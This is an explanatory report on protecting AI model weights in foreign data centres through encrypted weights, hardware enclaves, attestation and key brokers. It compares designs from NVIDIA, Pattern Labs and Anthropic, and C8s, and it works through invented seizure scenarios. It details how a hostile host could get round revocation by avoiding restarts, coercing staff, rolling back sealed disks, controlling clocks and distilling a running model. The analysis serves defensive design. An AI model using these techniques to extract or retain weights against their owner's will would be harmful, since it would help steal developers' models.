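# Attestation-Gated Release and Revocation of Model Weight Keys When a Foreign Host Seizes a Data Centre

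## Encrypted weights, enclaves and key release

Attestation-gated key release lets an AI developer run a model on someone else's computers without giving the model to their owner. The developer stores an encrypted copy of the model at the data centre and keeps the decryption key on a server elsewhere. That server sends the key only when a machine at the data centre supplies cryptographic evidence of which hardware and software it is running. The technique comes from cloud computing, where banks and hospitals rent machines but would rather not trust the provider with their records. AI developers now need it for a harder problem, because some of the largest new data centres for their models are being built in countries whose governments could seize the buildings.

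A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they need protecting because anyone who has them in readable form can run the model and alter it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimates that the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage and as they cross a network, but the processor needs their real values to answer a user's question, a process called inference. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this problem by computing directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for inference at this scale. The weights therefore have to sit decrypted in the memory of a machine inside the building for as long as that machine serves users. The design must stop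 whoever controls the building from reading that memory.

### Why a developer would serve a model from the Gulf

Large AI data centres draw gigawatts of electricity. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that grid connections can take years in parts of the United States and that some counties have moratoriums on new construction, while Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive siting rules and sovereign wealth to invest. Users also get faster answers from machines near them.

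On 15 May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati AI company G42 is building. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, and the campus will reserve its computing capacity for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, NVIDIA and SoftBank (G42, 2025). The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026 and that officials were considering spreading the later phases over several sites because of the war with Iran. In return for American chips,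 the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States.

Saudi Arabia struck its own agreement in May 2025 and signed an AI memorandum with Washington that November. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the memorandum gives the kingdom access to American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. The commercial pitch resembles the Emirati one. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* names land, energy and geography as the advantages, and regional and global customers as the intended market. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes a partnership between the developer xAI and Humain, the Saudi counterpart of G42.

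On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce cleared G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips each, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* attaches "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them or mention model weights. The public terms therefore leave protection of the weights to the developer.

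### Who controls what

Four parties meet in such a building.

| Party | What it controls | At Stargate UAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The weights, the software that loads them, the rules for releasing the key | OpenAI |
| Host | The building, power, network links, and the software that manages the machines | G42, and the Emirati state behind it |
| Chip maker | The secrets inside each chip and the certificates that vouch for them | NVIDIA, for the GPUs |
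| Customer | The questions it sends and the answers it gets back | Businesses and government agencies |

"Host" here means both the operator and any state that can command the operator. In Abu Dhabi the two are hard to separate because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times. The state may also be a customer, since Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has spoken of connecting every Emirati government agency to the cluster.

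Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the developer, host and customer as potential attackers of one another. All three have to trust the chip maker, because they rely on its signature when they cannot inspect the machine themselves.

### The enclave

An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's administrator should be unable to read. An enclave for a large AI model consists of a confidential virtual machine on the central processor and one or more GPUs in a confidential mode.

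A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. A program called the hypervisor controls these virtual machines and can normally read everything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's processors prevent that. A small security processor on the chip generates a new encryption key for every virtual machine it launches. The memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it on the way back, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only ciphertext. Other hardware checks detect attempts to swap the virtual machine's memory pages or replay old ones.

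The hypervisor can still pause the virtual machine, starve it of resources or shut it down. AMD's design does not guarantee availability, because no chip can keep running once the operator cuts the power. More importantly here, the design also assumes that whoever houses the machine will not attack the silicon with probes and similar tools. Asad and colleagues note that it treats the hosting company as untrusted when operating the hypervisor but trusted when keeping the hardware. That is reasonable for a commercial cloud provider with a reputation to lose. In a seizure, however, the host or a force that displaces it takes control of the machines against the developer's will, so the developer can no longer trust whoever holds the hardware. Researchers have already shown that physical attacks of this kind are practical.

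GPUs need their own protection because the weights end up in their memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined NVIDIA's confidential mode on H100 GPUs, much of which NVIDIA has never documented. By their reconstruction, the confidential virtual machine encrypts the weights under a key it shares with the GPU and places them in unprotected memory. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory, where they remain unencrypted. A firewall keeps the host out of that region, and the team tested part of it by reading all of the roughly four million register addresses that the GPU exposes to the host. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 still returned values, whose purpose only NVIDIA knows.

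Elsewhere they found that some metadata leaked, such as the status of driver calls. They reached no verdict on the path that carries the weights, because it runs through closed NVIDIA software. Large models had a further gap because they have to be spread over several GPUs. NVIDIA's first multi-GPU arrangement for these chips encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not the fast links between GPUs. Encryption of those links is expected in the later Blackwell generation.

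### Attestation, from measurement to certificate

Isolation is of little use to a developer who cannot check remotely whether it is switched on. Attestation provides that check through a statement, signed by a chip, about which hardware and software are running.

The software part rests on a measurement, a cryptographic hash that identifies what the machine loaded into the enclave. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two inputs with the same one. AMD's security processor builds the measurement one memory page at a time:

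new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384 of the page, address, page type, permissions)

Each step uses the previous step's result, so changing one byte, moving a page or loading two pages in a different order changes the final value. The developer calculates the expected value beforehand and compares it with the final one. The build process must produce identical files every time, since even a different timestamp inside a program would change the hash.

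A measurement covers only what was there at launch, such as the firmware and the operating system kernel, and the weights arrive afterwards. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the measured program is a generic loader that contains no secrets. It obtains the key and then decrypts whatever model it receives. A matching measurement therefore shows that the right loader started, but not that the loader is free of bugs or that nobody has broken into it since.

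To stop the host from recording a signed report and replaying it later, the developer's server sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. AMD's report has 64 bytes that the software in the enclave can fill as it likes. If the software puts the nonce there, the chip's signature covers it, and the server can verify that the report was made after it sent the nonce. The same bytes can carry a hash of both the nonce and a public key that the enclave has just created. The server can then encrypt its reply with that key so that only that enclave can decrypt it.

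A verifier can trust the signature on a report because a chain of certificates links it to the chip's manufacturer. Each AMD chip derives the key that signs its reports from secrets fused into the silicon at the factory. Such a secret, which gives the chip its authority to sign, is called its platform key. AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual chip at its current firmware version, and the chip signs the report. A careful verifier starts from its own stored copy of AMD's root certificate, checks each link in the chain, and consults AMD's list of withdrawn certificates. NVIDIA's GPUs have a separate chain of five certificates, and the verifier asks an NVIDIA service whether each one is still valid. Withdrawing a certificate is one form of revocation, which means taking back a permission, certificate or key that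 has been granted.

These protections fail for any chip whose platform key an attacker extracts, as researchers have done on one AMD generation. An AMD report also covers only the software, the firmware, the platform's settings and usually the chip's identity, not where the machine is or who controls the building. A developer can restrict key release to enrolled chips, those whose identities it recorded at installation, but an enrolled chip produces the same attestation reports after a seizure as before.

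### The key broker

The developer encrypts the weight file with a data key, and commonly encrypts that key with a second key that never leaves a key management system. A service called the key broker checks attestation and hands out the data key. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, describes a prototype in which the broker compares the attested values with a stored policy and the key management system then applies its own policy. If both checks pass, the broker encrypts the key for the requesting enclave and sends it.

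Where the broker runs matters as much as what it checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider placing the key service with the host's cloud, on a machine the developer owns, or inside an enclave. The host's cloud service is convenient, but a host that controls the key service can bypass its software rules and decrypt the weights. An intruder who steals an administrator's account and edits the access policy can also decrypt them. A broker on the developer's premises avoids this, but every key request must then cross a network link.

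Some designs reduce that dependence by storing a sealed key on disk. Only the same chip running the same software can unseal it, so the machine can restart without contacting the broker. Other designs increase the dependence with a key lease, which lets the enclave hold the key for a limited time. The enclave must then renew the lease or stop and erase the key. Renewal usually requires heartbeat re-attestation, which is a fresh attestation at regular intervals. An enclave fails closed if it refuses service when it cannot complete a check, for example because it cannot reach the broker.

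### Four places to steal from

The encrypted file on disk is the easiest thing to take. Whoever holds the building can copy it, and the developer may never find out. The copy is useless without the key, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later", where a thief stores the file until the key service is compromised or somebody breaks the cipher. Encrypting the next release under a new key does not protect copies already made of the old one.

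The data key in the broker is tiny compared with the encrypted weights file, and it opens every copy of that file. A host that cannot physically reach the broker can still try to obtain the key through stolen credentials, a recruited employee or a forged attestation. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. This suits a system that rarely loads its model, but is a poor fit for frequent renewal.

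Enclave memory holds both the key and the decrypted weights, so an attacker who defeats the hardware isolation needs nothing from the broker or the disk.

The model's answers leave the enclave by design. If an attacker can query a running model at will but cannot read its weights, the model is an inference oracle. With enough of its answers, the attacker can train a second model to imitate it, a process called distillation. The copy is imperfect, but memory encryption cannot prevent it because customers need to be able to read the answers.

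### An invented facility and four ways to lose it

A hypothetical facility has 100 servers with eight GPUs each and serves one model, encrypted under one data key. The broker is in the developer's country. Each server runs one enclave, which holds a complete copy of the weights and a 24-hour lease. The enclave renews its lease every hour, and each renewal resets the lease to 24 hours. If each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, like those that Gu and colleagues tested, a server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for roughly 500 billion weights at one byte per weight. On an ordinary day, the broker handles 2,400 renewals, and the same data key is present in 100 enclaves at once.

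If the host cuts the network links, each enclave has between 23 and 24 hours left, because it renewed within the past hour. Users inside the country can keep getting answers until that time runs out and the enclaves fail closed. A server that restarts in the meantime stays down unless it has a sealed key, because it cannot request a new one from the broker. To the developer, the first hours of the cutoff look much like the effects of a damaged cable.

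If the host instead switches the machines off and removes them, the decrypted weights are lost unless a physical attack recovers them before they fade from memory. The host still has the encrypted file, any sealed keys, and the genuine chips from 100 servers, with their platform keys intact. Those chips can still produce valid attestations, but whether the broker releases the data key to them again depends on the developer's instructions.

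Taking the machines while they run is worse for the developer, because the weights are then in memory and the host can work on the hardware or query the model. If the host leaves the links up and lets the hourly attestations go through, the broker will keep renewing until somebody at the developer learns of the takeover and stops the renewals. After that, the enclaves again have at most 24 hours.

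Coercion of staff may leave no such moment. Brookings notes that host governments can have legal powers to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations, and a state can also pressure individuals. A technician might fit a device to a server during routine maintenance. A local employee might pass on a password, which is a reason to give nobody in the host country the right to edit the broker's policy. The machines stay in place and run the same software, so every attestation passes and all 100 leases renew each hour for as long as the coercion stays hidden.

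## NVIDIA's reference design, which releases a key at every start

NVIDIA has published a design for running a proprietary model on machines its developer does not own. An enclave attests when it starts and receives the key. The design has no leases, so the enclave does not have to request the key again until it restarts. Version 1.0 came out in May 2026, and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes it as ready for production use in regulated industries. The design is meant for companies, such as banks, that want a leading model on machines they control. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, the customer keeps its data private and the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights".

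A developer can sue a bank that breaks this bargain, but suing a state that has just seized a data centre is unlikely to get the weights back. In a seizure, the developer therefore depends on the technology alone.

### From signed image to decrypted weights

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* starts with the developer, who builds and signs a workload image (the package of software that will serve the model), encrypts the weights, and writes a policy that sets out which machines may have the key.

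The host and the company that supplies the confidential-computing software then register reference values, which are the measurements and settings that a correct machine should report. They cover the virtual machine's operating system, the workload image and the state of the GPUs. It makes sense for a host such as a bank to take part, since it knows its own machines. But after a seizure, a host that could register values without approval could add the measurement of a program that writes the key to disk. The developer, or somebody it trusts, therefore has to approve every entry.

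Next the host prepares the machines. It switches the GPUs into confidential mode and runs Kubernetes, a widely used system that assigns programs to the machines in a cluster. Programs that Kubernetes places on one machine normally share its operating system, which lets the machine's administrator look inside them. NVIDIA's design adds Kata Containers, open-source software that starts each workload in a virtual machine of its own, here a confidential one. Kubernetes also normally lets an administrator run commands inside a live workload. As NVIDIA explains in its overview of the software, a policy inside the virtual machine blocks unauthorised commands. Attestation covers that policy too, so the host cannot swap in a looser one unnoticed. (A second version of the design does without Kubernetes and has almost the same rules for keys.)

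At this point the enclave can reach the encrypted weights but has no key. The exchange that follows, which NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes in some detail, goes like this:

1. Software in the enclave contacts the key broker and asks for the model key.
2. The enclave obtains a fresh nonce.
3. The enclave collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, adds the measurements of its own software and policy, and sends everything to the broker.
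4. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with the reference values. That service can hand part of the job to the chip makers' own verification services.
5. If the evidence passes, the broker returns a token, and the enclave uses the token to request the key.
6. The broker fetches the key from a key management system and sends it through an encrypted channel.
7. Software in the enclave gives the readable key to the program that serves the model. That program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts taking questions.

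A single mismatch should stop the process. The verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features, GPUs in an unapproved state, and revoked certificates.

Step 4 can make starting an enclave depend on NVIDIA as well. Red Hat sells a version of this software, and its *Chapter 1. Discover* tells customers to run the broker on a separate cluster in a trusted environment. That broker forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's cloud service, because Red Hat does not yet support checking it locally in release 1.12. Each start therefore needs two working connections, one from the enclave to the broker and one from the broker to NVIDIA. If the broker is in the developer's country, the host can cut only the first. An outage at NVIDIA or a decision by the company could also hold up a start. Red Hat still classes GPU attestation as a preview feature and advises against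 using it in production.

After step 7, a program inside the host's building has the key. The broker has no further role, and no later step takes the key back.

### Who can release the key and who can stop the machine

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives control of the keys to a key-release authority, separate from whoever runs the machines. The authority owns the reference values, the verification rules, the release policy and the key store's settings. By default it has no administrative rights over the cluster.

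Several organisations could act as this authority, including the developer itself. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for virtual machines also allows the software supplier to run a trusted release service, and that version of the design puts the key store on the customer's premises. The choice matters a great deal to a developer worried about seizure, because the authority can approve new software to receive the key. An authority with offices and staff in the host country is within reach of that country's police.

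NVIDIA also leaves much of the authority's equipment to others. Its open-source stack does not include the vault that stores the keys, and NVIDIA calls for a hardware-backed product for this. NVIDIA's *Attestation* covers only a test installation of the broker and refers readers to the open-source project for production installations.

The host is responsible for keeping the service available. NVIDIA acknowledges that the host can delete a workload, block the network, refuse to launch anything or turn off the power, and offers no defence against these actions. A developer who mainly fears theft can accept this, since a server without power cannot answer queries, but a host that keeps the servers on is a harder problem.

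In NVIDIA's table, the developer is not trusted to administer the customer's infrastructure. Under NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the developer also disables interactive administration in the workload image, which is sensible because the host might find any such entrance. The developer therefore has no standard way to log in and shut down its own model, and has to ask the host to do it, even after a seizure, when the host is the adversary.

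NVIDIA lists several dangers that the design does not cover, and three of them bear directly on a seizure:

- **Physical attack.** NVIDIA's overview advises that the machines should be in physically secure data centres. A seized data centre may be very secure, but the guards will be keeping the developer out. For eight-GPU servers built on H100 chips, NVIDIA lists only the mode that leaves the fast links between GPUs unencrypted, which gives an attacker with the hardware one more place to tap.
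- **Side channels.** These are by-products of computing, such as timing or power use, from which an attacker can work out secrets. A host with the machines to itself has plenty of time to measure them.
- **A compromised key-release administrator.** Such a person can add a hostile program to the approved list, and every later check will then pass. The host does not need to break any hardware if it can bribe or threaten the right employee.

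The design also does not protect against bugs in the developer's own serving software. An attacker who exploits one from the network gets the same access as that software, which attestation has already approved.

### What happens when the developer disables a key

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* contains tests for customers to run before they rely on an installation. In one test, the developer disables the model key, and the expected result is that decryption "fails during boot or startup". The table below lists this test with others that could matter in a seizure. Its last column follows from the release flow, in which an enclave contacts the broker only to get a key.

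| Event | Result NVIDIA expects | Effect on an enclave that already has the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer disables the key | Decryption fails at boot or startup | None |
| The developer moves to a new key and retires the old one | The old key is unavailable | None; it goes on serving the old weights |
| Certificates or other verification data expire or go missing | Attestation fails before key release | None until it next attests |
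| The broker or key store goes down | The workload fails closed | None until it next needs the key |
| The host alters the image or launch settings | The altered workload gets no key | None |

Two requirements in NVIDIA's tests seem to apply only at startup, although their wording could also mean that a running server stops. A service whose key the developer has disabled should not "run with stale access", and a workload should fail closed when the broker is down. The evidence that NVIDIA tells testers to keep is a startup error for the first and the identifier of a key request for the second, and a running enclave produces neither. In the only test clearly aimed at a live workload, an administrator tries to run commands in it or copy its memory and is expected to fail.

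NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires fresh evidence before a key is released, and refusal if the evidence does not match. It does not require an enclave to attest again later or to give up a key it holds. The emergency measure in *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* "stops key release", which affects the next request. *Limitations and Open Questions* refers only to restrictions on container software, machine settings and the like, so NVIDIA does not seem to regard the lack of a remote stop as a limitation.

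A switch on the GPU side comes closer. NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) describes a "ready-state" that the GPU driver uses to track whether the machine has passed attestation. If something sets it to zero after attestation, the driver fails to load until the whole virtual machine is reset. NVIDIA mentions this as a mistake to avoid. The switch belongs to the driver inside the virtual machine, and the broker has no connection to it in the release flow.

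A restart gives the key broker a chance to withhold the key. When the GPU driver exits, it destroys the session keys it shares with the GPU, and the GPU will not open a new session until a reset has scrubbed it. By then the weights are gone from GPU memory, and the new enclave must request the key from the broker like any other enclave.

Because the developer writes the serving program, it could add the missing stop itself, as a timer that enforces a lease. The measurement would cover the timer, so the host could not remove it and still get the key. NVIDIA accepts any implementation that produces equivalent evidence and keeps the same trust boundaries, so the addition would not conflict with the design.

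### The hypothetical facility without leases

Suppose the hypothetical facility of 100 servers follows NVIDIA's design as written and so has no leases. Suppose also that each server restarts at random about once every 100 days because of crashes, repairs and power trouble. The 100-day figure is invented, and a real one could be quite different.

If the host cuts the links, the 100 running servers carry on. They have the key and the weights, and local users can still reach them. A server that restarts asks for the key, gets no answer and stays down. The facility therefore shrinks only as fast as its servers restart, and the expected number still running after *t* days is:

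100 × e^(−t/100)

That gives 74 servers still running after 30 days, 37 after 100 days and two or three after a year. The expected time until the last one goes down is 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) days, or about 519 days. With the 24-hour leases, all 100 would stop within a day.

Even these numbers are probably too optimistic from the developer's point of view. A host that understands the arrangement will avoid restarts by postponing firmware updates, protecting the power supply and leaving working machines alone. It also needs only one server to keep running, because it can use that server as an inference oracle, and the server's memory holds a full copy of the weights that anyone able to mount a physical attack could extract.

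If the links stay up and the developer disables the key, running servers again carry on, but the broker refuses the key to any that restart. The facility therefore loses working servers at the same rate as when the links are cut. Disabling the key is still worth doing even if the host has already cut the links. Otherwise the host could reconnect later, restart its idle servers and obtain the key, because nothing in the attestation evidence shows that the building has been seized.

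The developer would also know very little about what was still running. With leases, the broker handled 2,400 renewals a day. Under NVIDIA's design, it would receive about one key request a day from this facility, each when a server restarted. The broker's log would show when each server last received the key but not whether it was still on. Other evidence that a server is running comes through the host. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* says that the workload can report on its own health but that the host decides whether to collect the reports.

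A practical advantage of NVIDIA's choice is that a three-day cable fault would stop only about three of this facility's 100 servers, whereas with 24-hour leases it would stop all of them. A bank that has paid for the hardware and has no plans to steal the model therefore has a good reason to leave leases out. A commercial developer in a dispute with such a customer may also be content to wait for the next restart. But because running servers need no new key, a hostile host can keep using the model for months.

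### Where Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for more

The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic describes nearly the same key release. Its requirements do not include renewal either. They are stricter than NVIDIA's mainly in how the developer looks after the system around the release.

When a developer retires an enclave program, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing that program's access to the key, especially if it was retired for a security flaw. Otherwise an attacker can start the old program, get the key with a genuine attestation and then exploit the flaw, an attack they call "bring your own vulnerable enclave". A host that has seized a data centre may well have old images on its disks. NVIDIA tells operators in its change-control rules to keep earlier measurements so that they can roll back if an update goes wrong. The developer can follow both pieces of advice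 only by storing the old measurements but removing them from the approved list.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want the parties to be able to audit the enclave's source code and confirm that the finished program matches it, preferably through a build that anyone can repeat with identical results. NVIDIA thinks signed software and measured builds are usually enough and leaves source review to customers with higher security needs. A developer facing a hostile state surely has such needs, since the enclave also contains software that other companies wrote.

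Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using one key for too many copies of a model. In the hypothetical facility, separate keys would let the developer disable one server without affecting the other 99. They would help less against theft, because the host has every encrypted copy and each one decrypts to the same weights, so a single leaked key would expose them.

Their suggestion to keep the key service offline by default fits NVIDIA's design rather well. If the facility needs a key about once a day, the developer could connect the service for a few minutes each time, perhaps after a person has checked the request. A thief with stolen credentials would then have little time to use them, but a crashed server would have to wait for the service to be connected before it could restart.

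The biggest difference is over physical attack, which NVIDIA excludes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count it among the risks of the underlying hardware, though they accept that a given system may treat some of those risks as out of scope. They also cite the research organisation RAND, which calls for enclaves that resist physical attack when a dangerous model's weights need protection from attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable states. NVIDIA's design does not claim to provide such enclaves.

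RAND also wants the enclave itself to generate and store the key that encrypts the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key service then effectively has to run inside the enclave too. That would protect the key from a thief in the developer's own offices, but it would make revocation harder. If the enclave is in the host's building, so is the key service, and a developer that learns of a seizure no longer has a server on its own premises that can refuse the next request.

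## Key brokers inside the facility and keys sealed to a machine

Operators still have good reason to want the key service in the building. A remote broker makes every restart depend on a network link, and an accident that cuts the power can easily cut the link too. In the hypothetical facility, a three-day cable fault stops about three of the 100 servers. If the power also fails during the fault and every server restarts, all 100 stay down until somebody repairs the cable.

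Latency is a weak reason to put the key broker inside the facility. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) lists latency among the reasons to run models on the customer's own machines, along with cost, choice of model, sovereignty and disconnected operation. But a user's question never passes through the key broker, so moving the broker closer could only speed up restarts, and only by a little. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) measured about 188 milliseconds for a complete attestation in *CVM-Store*, a storage system for confidential virtual machines. Their system reads from disk at up to 13.3 GiB per second, and at that speed the facility's 500 gigabytes of weights would still take about 35 seconds to load.

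An air-gapped site, which its owner deliberately keeps off outside networks, has to hold the key inside, along with everything the verifier would normally look up. NVIDIA tells such sites to store the reference values for GPU firmware in advance, and NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product, Trust Outpost, that keeps local copies of those values and of the data on withdrawn certificates. A local copy can be out of date, so a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has withdrawn may keep passing attestation for a while. NVIDIA expects attestation to fail once the data expires, but a host that controls the verifier's clock might be able to delay that.

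### NVIDIA's key store on the customer's premises

In the virtual-machine version of NVIDIA's design, the developer supplies a complete virtual machine image and the host launches it. According to NVIDIA, the developer loads the model key and its release policy into a key management system on the customer's premises. Each time the virtual machine starts, it goes through the usual release flow, except that both ends are in the same building.

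NVIDIA validated this version with two products from the security company Fortanix, one that checks attestation and one that stores keys. Fortanix sells each as a hosted service or for installation on the customer's premises. NVIDIA leaves the choice of layout to Fortanix and the customer's security team. A developer worried about seizure would want a say in that choice, because it determines whether the host can reach the key.

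NVIDIA gives the developer control of the key policy and the customer control of the infrastructure. If the developer has remote access to the key store, it can disable the key, and the next server to restart will fail to get it. If the host cuts the link, the store keeps applying the last policy the developer loaded, which releases the key to any approved machine that attests correctly. The seized machines still attest correctly, so they will continue to receive the key.

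The host therefore does not need to break into the store. NVIDIA's emergency procedure allows the operator to relaunch or replace a virtual machine to restore service. NVIDIA withholds production keys only if the relaunch changed a measured component, so a hostile operator can repeat the procedure with the original image as often as it likes.

With a local store, the developer also loses the view of the facility that a remote broker's log gives it. The log is in the building, and NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* makes the platform operator and the security team responsible for the feed that carries it to the monitoring system. A host that was able to forge attestations with a stolen platform key could try them on the store without the developer noticing.

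### C8s and its two ways of delivering a key

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a version of Kubernetes that the company Confidential AI designed for clusters whose administrators may be hostile. The design puts the key broker in an enclave inside the cluster. The operator checks the broker's attestation by hand once, when setting up the cluster, and the broker then checks everything else.

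The broker normally runs as two copies that share a signing key and keep it only in protected memory. A new copy gets the key from an existing one after attesting to it. If all copies stop at once, the signing key is lost and the operator has to set up the broker again.

The model key is separate, and the broker does not store it. When an enclave requests it, the broker checks the machine's measurement and firmware, the program requesting the key, and that key's policy. The next step depends on the delivery mode.

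**Wrapped brokering** is the default. The key's owner, here the developer, runs what Asad and colleagues call a deposit service to hold the model key.

1. The enclave creates a key pair and obtains an attestation report that covers the public half.
2. The broker checks the report and forwards it to the deposit service with the public key.
3. The deposit service checks the attestation again for itself. If it is satisfied, it encrypts the model key with the enclave's public key.
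4. The broker passes the result on to the enclave, which alone can decrypt it.

**Direct brokering** is for owners whose key management system cannot encrypt a key for an arbitrary enclave, a common limitation of cloud products. The broker attests to that system, receives the model key unencrypted and passes it on. The key is in the broker's memory only briefly, but an attacker who controls the broker can read every key that passes through it.

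Only wrapped brokering involves the owner in every release and provides the evidence needed to judge it. Direct mode also involves the owner's system each time, but that system checks the broker and relies on the broker to have checked the enclave. The broker relies on a list of approved measurements that the operator signs. After a seizure, the host might use the operator's signing key to approve a program that copies weights to disk. A deposit service that keeps its own list of measurements could refuse that program, but a key management system in direct mode would receive only a request from a genuine broker.

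These protections work only if the developer encrypts the weights before uploading them. C8s also lets an owner upload unencrypted weights for the platform to encrypt, which is convenient but gives the host a chance to copy them before encryption.

Sharing an enclave between several workloads creates another weak point. Asad and colleagues describe one enclave per workload as the default, but Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the company's main mode as one enclave around a whole machine. Two programs on that machine then produce the same hardware report. C8s distinguishes them with extra evidence, signed by software whose key comes from the broker. A deposit service that accepts this evidence must again trust the broker, so a developer would do better to insist on a separate enclave for its model.

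Even with the broker in the building, servers cannot restart during an outage if the deposit service is in the developer's country, because a cut link stops wrapped brokering just as it stops a remote broker. The developer could put the deposit service in the building too, but that would be much like NVIDIA's local store. Confidential AI also shows a simpler arrangement in which the developer gives the broker both the key and the policy, but it has the same drawback if the broker is local.

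The enclave around a local broker must also withstand attacks by whoever controls the building, but Asad and colleagues, like AMD, exclude physical attacks from their threat model. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2025) considers confidential computing too weak to protect data from a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. A host capable of such an attack could target either the broker or the 100 servers.

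### Sealing a key to one chip

With a sealed key, the enclave needs the broker only for its first start. It stores the data key on its own disk, encrypted with a second key that the chip can recalculate at each restart.

AMD's processors support sealing directly. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes how software in a confidential virtual machine can request a key derived from a root key, and gives sealing as one use for it. In code posted to the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML), the request specifies the root key, which facts about the virtual machine to mix into the derived key, and version numbers for the virtual machine and the firmware. One possible root is the key that signs the chip's attestation reports, which Google's copy of the documentation calls the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key.

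With the measurement among the chosen facts, the calculation is roughly:

sealing key = KDF(chip's root key, measurement, firmware version)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way calculation that always gives the same key for the same inputs. The whole procedure goes like this:

1. On its first start, the enclave attests to the remote broker and receives the data key.
2. The enclave requests a sealing key from the chip's security processor.
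3. The security processor calculates it from the root key, which never leaves the chip, the measurement it took at launch and the firmware version.
4. The enclave encrypts the data key with the sealing key and writes the result to disk.
5. After a restart, the same software makes the same request, gets the same sealing key and recovers the data key.

Step 5 needs no network because all three inputs to the calculation are inside the server. If the host alters the software, the measurement changes and the security processor produces a different key, which will not open the file. Moving the disk to another server also fails, because that server's chip has a different root key.

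Legitimate updates also break the seal. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lists the kernel, drivers and inference server among the components that change the measurement, so the enclave must go back to the broker after any of them is updated. A host that has seized the machines can avoid this by not updating them. The model will keep working on the old software, and the developer has had no control over whether it runs since step 1.

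### Restoring an old disk

The developer might try to limit the use of a sealed key by storing a permission with it. Suppose the sealed file allows ten restarts, and the enclave subtracts one each time. The host can copy the disk while the count is still ten, use up the restarts and then restore the old copy. The chip will unseal the old file because the same software sealed it on the same chip.

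*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trick with a program that counts password guesses on disk and blocks the account after ten. An attacker crashes the machine, restores the disk to a state before the last guess and restarts. Repeating this gives unlimited guesses. While running, the program can detect a swapped disk by comparing what it reads with a checksum in memory. A crash wipes that memory, so the restarted program cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash.

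An expiry date is a little harder to get around. The enclave can save the latest time it received from the developer and refuse to start if its clock shows an earlier one. But a host that controls the clock can restore an older copy of the disk, which contains an earlier saved time, and set the clock to match. Chu and colleagues point out that rollback protection does not help a program that relies on the host for the time. A remote order to delete the sealed key is no safer, since the host can put the deleted file back.

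The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) explains how programs use one with Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. To save data, the program raises a hardware counter by one and seals the new value with the data as a version number. If the counter stands at 42 and a restored file has version 41, the program can detect that the file is old.

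Detecting an old file does not restore the current one, so detection alone turns a rollback into a denial of service, as Chu and colleagues note. That would be a serious problem for a hospital database, but a developer whose server has been seized would want it to refuse to start.

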